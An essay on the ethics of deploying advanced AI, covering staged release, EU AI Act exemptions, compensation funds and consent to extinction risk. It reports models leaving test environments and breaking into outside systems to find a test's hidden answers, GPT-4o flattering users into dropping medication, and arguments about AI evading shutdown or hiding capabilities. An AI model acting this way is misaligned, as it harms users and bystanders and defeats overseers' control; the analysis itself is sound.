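OpenAI argues that releasing systems to the public in stages is itself a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it says that tests cannot predict everything people will do with a model, so some faults appear only in use, and that it is better to find them in weaker models than in stronger ones. It also argues that gradual release gives people and governments time to adapt and write rules. They would not have that time if a company developed a very powerful system in private and released it all at once.

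This is close to the incremental approach van de Poel favours, and an episode in April 2025 supports part of it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Dai and colleagues recount that the updated model encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI restored the earlier version about a week after the update.

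OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that, before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version. But users' approval is weak evidence of safety when the fault is that the model pleases them too much. OpenAI later said that going ahead was the wrong decision.

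Dai and colleagues also point out that OpenAI noticed the flattery because it was easy to post about, since it affected nearly everyone and made funny screenshots. A fault that harmed only a few people, in ways they preferred to keep private, might have gone unnoticed. They propose a permanent system that would collect users' reports and look for patterns, as health agencies do with the side effects of vaccines. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their later analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum found that talk of therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a trend that someone could have spotted almost as it happened.

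OpenAI's models become more capable gradually, but each new standard model quickly reaches an enormous number of people. In October 2025 the company said that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and estimated that 0.15 per cent of them, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a faulty update led to a dangerous answer for just 1 in 1,000 of that group, it would endanger about 1,200 people a week, whereas the COVID-19 challenge trials exposed a few dozen screened adults at a time.

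A company can reverse an update much more easily than its consequences. OpenAI could restore the old model in days, but it could not undo what someone had done after stopping their medication. A company cannot even recall a model that it has published for anyone to download. Users' attachment can also make a model hard to withdraw. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that it soon gave paying customers access again. The model had become hard to withdraw little more than a year after its release, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

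A person who uses a chatbot at home can withdraw by closing the account, but an employee whose manager requires it cannot, and neither can people affected by someone else's use. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor observes that companies are building generative AI into the base layers of applications that people can hardly avoid. Taylor's examples include teachers and judges who had to adapt to a product they had not asked for. Teachers have had to deal with students who use ChatGPT to cheat on exams, and judges with briefs that cite invented cases.

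The case for releasing an AI system gradually is good for faults that are mild, easy to notice and quick to correct, provided the company starts with few people and listens to testers who have doubts. The case is weak for rare but fatal harms, and it cannot justify a risk in which everyone shares the same fate, since the first failure might leave no chance to learn from it.

### Agents that left their test environments

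In July 2026 a test endangered people who were not using the product. The Next Web reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were searching for the hidden answers to OpenAI's test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that experts said it illustrated the danger of losing control over advanced systems.

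Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both cases were closer to the transplant of an animal organ, where the danger is that something will escape from a supervised experiment. Neither was a release in which society was meant to learn by using the product.

Hugging Face had not agreed to host OpenAI's test. Any company with computers online expects attacks, but that does not mean it consents to them. Hugging Face could at least maintain its own defences, which bystanders near a Zika trial could hardly do. Even so, a test of dangerous abilities should not depend on outsiders having good enough defences.

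A developer has good reason to test whether a model can hack, because the alternative is to release it without knowing. But that does not justify leaving the model a way out of the test environment. As in Uber's case, the strongest complaint is about the missing safeguard rather than the decision to test.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already supplied some documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the office has asked the leading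 developers whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

Stanciuc (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales if it found a breach.

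However, the Commission may not have jurisdiction over the tests. The Act's text, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the two incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

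The exclusion would seem not to apply if the model was already on sale when the company ran the test. It also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's live systems is no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines a real-world test as one that gathers data on a system used for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the Act does not define real-world conditions in general, which leaves the boundary unclear even for planned tests, such as running a medical system silently alongside the staff.

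*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act's exceptions often do not fit how AI researchers work. A university group that publishes a model may have duties intended for companies. Both complaints can be right, because the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market and not on whom the research endangers. The law can therefore cover a harmless study and exempt a dangerous internal test. It would make more sense to exempt research only while its risks stay within the laboratory.

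### Keeping a model inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

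Keeping a model inside the company that developed it protects many people. Criminals cannot buy access to it, children cannot confide in it, and a fault cannot reach 800 million users overnight. Its users are mostly employees, who know more about the model than customers would and have chosen to work at the company.

But the organisations that agents entered in 2026 were not customers, and the models reached them during the developers' own tests. Holding back a release does not by itself protect such outsiders, much as taking the crew off an experimental rocket does not protect the people beneath its flight path. Outsiders might even be at greater risk if employees use a secret model more intensively because the company cannot sell it.

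Secrecy also removes the safeguards that OpenAI attributes to gradual release. Users cannot report faults in a model they have never seen, and legislators cannot adapt to it. If courts read the European exemption broadly, it might protect the company indefinitely. Outsiders bear the risk and get little in return beyond what the company later sells or publishes. An internal model therefore needs strong containment, and inspection by someone outside the company, at least as much as a public one does.

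### Compensation without fault

People who are hurt may find it difficult to get any compensation. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) examines this problem in regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. European governments must each have an AI sandbox running by August 2027. The companies usually remain liable for any damage, but most of the schemes Tran reviews don't specify whether the government is liable. Utah's rules expressly exempt the state from liability.

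A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed in some duty, but the regulator may have suspended the rule whose violation would have proved it. It may also be impossible to trace how the system reached its decision, or to tell which of several companies caused the error. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in February 2025.

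Tran wants the state to pay victims without asking who was at fault, as many countries do for people injured by vaccines. The main reason is that a government that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for the risk. A public fund would also spare victims from having to prove fault, stop one large claim from ruining a small company, and help people trust the tests. The pandemic set a precedent for acting fast, when the number of countries with such schemes for vaccines grew from 28 to more than 130 in about two years.

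The proposal works best for injuries like those from vaccines, where a particular person suffers an identifiable harm. Someone knocked down by a delivery robot in an approved test could get treatment and recover lost wages without spending years in court. The proposal works less well for some of Tran's examples, such as disinformation and the loss of privacy, because even if no one has to prove fault, someone still has to decide who was harmed, by what, and how much. The scheme would have covered the 2026 incidents only if the tests had taken place in a sandbox.

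Companies may take less care if taxpayers pay for their mistakes. Tran replies that compensating victims and deterring carelessness are separate aims, and that fines or other penalties can deter carelessness. This is right in principle, but sandboxes often suspend fines too. Small companies may need help with large claims, but the biggest AI developers can pay for the harm they do. The American vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose, is a possible model for a compromise. If AI developers paid into a similar fund in proportion to the number of people they exposed and the danger of the test, victims could get money quickly and developers would still have a reason to expose fewer people.

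## The argument that AI developers gamble with everyone's lives

A compensation fund would be useless if an AI system killed everyone. Some of the people building the most advanced systems think this could happen, and their companies are building them anyway. The argument against the companies has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing advanced AI exposes everyone alive to a serious risk of death.
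2. Nobody may expose people to such a risk unless they consent, or unless there is a justification that each of them could accept.
3. Nobody asked the people exposed, and none of them can withdraw.
4. Nobody has given an adequate justification.
5. The developers are therefore wrong to carry on as they are.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because the third premise rules out consent and the fourth rules out the only alternative. According to this argument, companies are wrong to develop AI the way they do now, but they might still be entitled to build the same systems later if they first made them much safer or got permission.

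The second premise is close to Scanlon's contractualism. It does not rule out driving or owning a toaster, because these impose tiny risks that almost everyone has reason to accept. Most of the disagreement is about how large the risk from AI is and whether anything justifies it.

### Planes, taxis and guinea pigs

In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 per cent chance it will crash and kill everyone on board. The figure came from a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered one question put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more.

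Aircraft engineers know how often similar planes have crashed, while the researchers were giving opinions on something that has never happened. Losing power over the future is also different from dying. But a passenger can refuse to board, and Harari and his co-authors complained that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on the plane.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, begins with a passenger and two close relatives in a taxi as a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

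Häggström notes three differences between the cases: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, the stakes are far greater, and the taxi driver at least asks. He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. That is doubtful for the stakes, because a useful model might do its users far more good than saving five minutes in a taxi. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence that the release was safe, because even a release with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would probably not cause one.

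Jacob Coxon brought the argument to a much larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the two companies were racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

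Two months later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" run by about a dozen people (Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*). He pointed out that aircraft makers, builders and drug companies have to demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, while AI companies do much of their own evaluation.

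Bengio objects to more than the lack of consent. People under a rocket's flight path have not consented to the launch either, but a regulator has checked the operator's estimate of the risk to them. If AI companies faced similar checks, the third premise would still be true, but the fourth would be harder to defend.

Less than two weeks before the lecture, Anthropic had filed a prospectus for selling its shares to the public. In it, the company acknowledged that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity and that its safety measures might not prevent them. Investors can respond to this warning by not buying the shares, but everyone else has no comparable way to decline the risk.

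### The case for a serious risk

Häggström begins his argument for the first premise by claiming that people could, perhaps quite soon, build machines vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Unless developers make sure that such a machine's goals fit human values, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

*The Problem*, by MIRI, a California research institute that has long warned of this danger, illustrates the last step with the chess program Stockfish. It needs no feelings to play relentlessly to win, whatever its opponent does. A far more capable system pursuing a goal in the outside world could treat people as obstacles in the same way, especially people who might switch it off. MIRI argues that developers cannot reliably prevent this, because they train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and cannot verify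 which goals the training has produced.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) replies that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. He adds that people could fight back with help from other AI systems on their side. He worries more about people using AI to hurt one another.

The first reply is weak because skill at achieving goals does not seem to guarantee that the goals are kind. A skilled poisoner, for example, understands that the victim wants to live but kills them anyway. The second reply is more promising, but it requires developers to make at least some very powerful systems reliably loyal, and MIRI doubts they can.

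Developers try to measure the danger by testing models before release. Häggström sees three problems with this. The tests cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, a clever enough model might hide what it can do, and the staff who run the tests are exposed to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. He therefore argues that the companies should have to show that their models are safe, much as drug companies must do for their products.

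### Whose estimate the 10 per cent is

The 10 per cent figure in the 2026 debate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Replying to Coxon, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. This is his own estimate, not an official company figure. He also said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

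Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively. The Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton has suggested 10 per cent within 20 years, but has also said he thinks the risk is more than 50 per cent. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, which could include disasters that many people survive.

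A forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 produced much lower figures. The median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so they had not seen most of the progress that now worries Hubinger.

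### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore all such figures. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable record or theory of extinction caused by AI. Estimates of that risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and there is no good way to check who judges such rare events well.

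They also argued that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to banning AI development on the basis of Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate. But a similar demand applies to the companies, because they are risking other people's lives on the belief that AI is safe, which reasonable people can also reject.

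Unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is small. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is right, and no risk otherwise. The sceptic should then put the risk at 1 in 1,000 over the decade, which would be unacceptable in a drug trial that enrolled people without asking them. To dismiss the first premise, the sceptic needs positive reasons to think the danger is remote.

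People who believe AI threatens everyone's lives need reasons for that belief, because anyone could use the same argument to demand action against an invented threat. The opinions of people who build AI are much weaker evidence than accident statistics. But they are still some evidence when many of these people agree about the danger, some have given up good jobs because of it, and their own models have broken out of test environments.

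The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to trusting such people at all. He argues that the industry has promoted a myth of men so brilliant that their inventions might destroy the world, and that journalists have hardly questioned the source of these claims. Skeptics have also suspected that talk of extinction helps companies advertise the power of their products. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

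Ball is right that skill in building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, but this does less to excuse developers who believe their own warnings. Someone who points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its ten chambers is loaded, is hardly excused if the gun turns out to be a toy. Similarly, a developer who sincerely puts the risk at 10 per cent and carries on is willing to gamble with everyone's lives, even if the danger is imaginary.

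### Ten per cent and the limits for other dangers

Hubinger's figure of a 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is about the same as flying, once a year for a decade, the imagined prototype whose crash would harm everyone on Earth. Britain's HSE limits the risk of death for a member of the public living near a hazardous plant to 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Hubinger's figure is about 100 times that limit.

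| Estimate of human extinction from AI | Average risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10 per cent in ten years | at least 1 in 95 | at least 100 times |
| Hinton's lower figure: 10 per cent in 20 years | about 1 in 190 | about 50 times |
| Specialists in 2022: 3 per cent by 2100 | about 1 in 2,600 | about 4 times |
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38 per cent by 2100 | about 1 in 20,000 | about half |

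The conclusion therefore depends on whose estimate one accepts. The superforecasters' estimate falls within HSE's limit for individuals, but it is about 50 times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

HSE did not design its limit for a shared-fate risk. If eight billion people each faced an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, about 800,000 would die every year. Regulators could count the deaths, look for the cause and tighten the rules. A shared-fate risk of the same size would most likely kill no one for centuries and then kill everyone at once, so no one could use the deaths to correct the limit. A limit set for risks that regulators can learn from may therefore be much too loose for a shared-fate risk.

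HSE's rule for industrial catastrophes would be a stricter standard if scaled up. It allows a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 50 people, which is 0.01 expected deaths a year. For the same number of expected deaths, the chance of an accident that would kill eight billion people could be no more than 1 in 800 billion per year. Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 40 million times higher.

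Häggström calculates that a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he does not declare it forbidden on that ground alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd results. The same reasoning could forbid crossing a street, since that has some minute chance of setting off events that end in a world war. This problem does not arise when the risk is 10 per cent, where the expected number of deaths is 800 million.

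Yearly limits may also be unsuitable for AI because most of the danger from superintelligence may come in the short period when someone first builds it, whereas a chemical plant is about as dangerous one year as the next. It may then make more sense to ask how much total risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's answer their "Faust parameter", and in 2023 he gave his own as 2 per cent. He reasoned that AI might help humanity survive the other threats it faces.

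Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after 35 releases. Several companies release models every year, so each could stay within the limit while together they exceeded it many times over. The FAA's limits for individual rocket launches have the same weakness.

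People have different Faust parameters, which also raises the question of whose limit should apply to everyone. Aaronson may accept a 2 per cent risk to his own life, but he cannot accept it for a neighbour whose limit is one in a million. Applying the most cautious person's limit would give that person a veto, while applying the median limit would expose half the population to more risk than they had accepted.

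### Developers who share the danger

Unlike a factory owner who lives far upwind of the fumes, AI developers would die along with everyone else if their systems caused human extinction, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. The exception in Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code for physicians who are also subjects might seem to support the developers.

Sharing the risk gives the developers no authority over anyone else's life, as the case of Lazear and the sleeping orderly showed. Häggström's taxi driver would also die in the crash, but his passengers may still refuse the jump. Several people who work on AI seem to think the danger is real and have stayed in their jobs, so fear of death has evidently not been enough to stop the work.

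Developers may also have more to gain than the people they endanger. A successful company would bring its founders great wealth and a place in history. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that purely self-interested people who want to stay alive could rationally accept more risk than would make sense for humanity as a whole. One reason could be that someone who cares only about their own lifespan gives no weight to the generations who would never be born.

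Age also affects who would benefit from the gamble. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it did not kill them. A 70-year-old with 20 years left would gain expected lifespan at any risk of death below 50 per cent, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below about 22 per cent. A risk between those figures, imposed on both, would raise the 70-year-old's expected lifespan and lower the child's.

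### The race with rivals

AI companies often say that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build the same systems. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

A careful company could sometimes justify developing AI on the grounds that its participation lowers the risk. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 12 per cent if only careless companies competed, and 10 per cent if a careful one joined them. By joining, the careful company would reduce the expected deaths by 160 million. Each person exposed to the risk would have reason to accept the company's decision to join, even though nobody had asked them.

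But the company has to be right that it is safer, and its arrival must not make the others hurry. The industry's history gives reason to doubt both. As Häggström recounts, the founders of DeepMind wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Distrust of DeepMind was part of the reason others started OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each company's founders could believe they were the responsible ones, but the companies cannot all be the safest, and each new one added a competitor.

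The argument also applies only while rivals would carry on. If every company would stop as long as the others did, the race would not justify any of them refusing an agreement to stop. Häggström compares the companies to players who always betray one another in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. A company that uses the race as an excuse should therefore be working for an enforceable agreement to slow down. In September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced AI.

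Chinese companies might not join such an agreement. Häggström replies that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world. That is a reason to negotiate, but the two sides might still be unable to verify each other's promises. If so, the race would still partly justify continuing, but it would not justify neglecting precautions that would only slightly reduce a company's lead.

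### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Delaying AI may also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which superintelligence might be able to cure. This argument is unexpected from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make people worry about extinction. He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table but will certainly die without an operation.

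Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases the average person's remaining life if

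(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The conclusion does not depend entirely on such long lives. If success gave people an average of 60 years instead of 40, launching would still add expected years at any risk below 33 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, superintelligence would need to add only about four and a half years.

If Bostrom is right, there may be a justification that each person could accept, because almost everyone's prospects would improve. Frick used the same kind of ex ante reasoning to defend giving a million children a vaccine that would fail to save about 1,000 of them from a deadly virus. Such a justification is a more direct challenge to the fourth premise than the race is, since it would apply even to a single company with no rivals.

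However, companies can delay launching superintelligence until they have made it safer. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population, would die during a year's delay. Suppose launching today has a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a successful launch would end almost all deaths at once. Waiting a year would then save lives on average if safety work reduced the risk to below about 9.3 per cent. Those assumptions favour launching early, because even superintelligent medicine would probably take time to reach everyone.

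In Bostrom's more detailed models, which include such delays, the best choice is often to wait between a few months and several years, depending on how dangerous the system is and how quickly researchers can make it safer. For many of the cases he considers, he favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His calculations therefore do not generally justify launching as soon as possible, and a company that refused to pause because of its competitors could not rely on them.

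The average also obscures large differences between people. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch of superintelligence than people who are young, healthy and content. A surgeon can operate on a dying patient without risking a healthy person's life, but a launch would endanger both.

The average of expected years is also the same whether a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 10 per cent of people. If success would give the survivors 1,400 years each, both launches are acceptable under the model. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 800 million people so that the rest could live longer. Frick could reply that the plan is acceptable only if nobody knows who will die, but even then it would be very hard to justify to the victims.

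Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and he says other factors matter to the final answer. Every earlier generation was also going to die, and if one of them had taken a similar gamble for longer lives and lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

### The patient's consent

Patients decide for themselves whether to have risky surgery. A surgeon who is sure that a bypass would lengthen a patient's life can recommend it, but cannot perform it on a competent adult who refuses. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Bostrom could answer that he was working out what would be good for people, which can inform a decision without settling who should make it.

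That answer is fair, but it means the surgery comparison cannot justify a launch by itself. Doctors do sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask. The people whom AI puts at risk can answer, and there is still time to ask many of them. Häggström suspects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

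The people who die while the world waits for a new AI system have not consented to the delay either. If each person could veto both launching and waiting, no option would be permissible, as with nuclear waste. But the two groups have different complaints. A company that releases a lethal system kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a company that holds back a promising one fails to save people from a disease it did not cause. Jonas thought deaths from the disease were a misfortune and not a wrong. Someone dying of cancer could reasonably object if a government banned a safe cure, but has a much weaker claim to a cure that might kill everyone else.

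The deaths from delay still give society a strong reason to speed up safety research and to use less dangerous AI systems in medicine. They also count against a permanent ban. Their main effect on the argument is that an indefinite delay also needs a justification.

### Who could authorise the risk

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes somewhat too far. In his 2025 paper, he asked for democratic approval through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he asked for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". If 60 per cent agreed, about 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had refused. Majority consent would therefore be more convincing as a minimum requirement than as a complete justification.

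The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a similar demand. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. These conditions resemble the permission and disclosure in informed consent. As in medicine, silence would count as a refusal. But the statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or how to measure support.

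Polls in 2026 did not suggest strong public support for AI development in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Franzen cites a third poll, by Blue Rose Research, in which 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten human survival. A think tank has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

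These polls are evidence that the companies lack permission, because nobody can presume the consent of people who object. A favourable poll would be weaker evidence that the companies had permission, because people who tell a pollster that they accept a risk have not waived any claim. The polls do not show that most Americans want to ban superintelligence, since people can think a technology is moving too fast and still want it. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people exposed to the risk.

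The US government has begun to examine the most advanced models before their release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

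An elected government that can stop a release gives it more authorisation than a company's own decision does. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework in early November, so voters could not easily judge how well officials were using this power. The framework also deals with release, while a dangerous model could escape during training or internal use. A government that says it is not licensing a model can hardly claim to have approved the risk on the public's behalf.

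In September, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. If Congress debated such a bill in public and rejected it, the companies would have a better claim to American authorisation than they have while Congress stays silent, but they would still have no authorisation from people in other countries.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. An American appeals court once dismissed as too speculative the fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The AI companies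 may find it awkward to make the same argument, because some of their own leaders have called the danger real.

If the plaintiffs won, a few organisations would have something close to a veto over a technology that billions of people might want. But a court could halt development until a legislature decided whether to allow it, which would return the choice to legislators whom voters can remove. If the companies won, that would show only that California law did not forbid what they were doing, not that the public had agreed to it.
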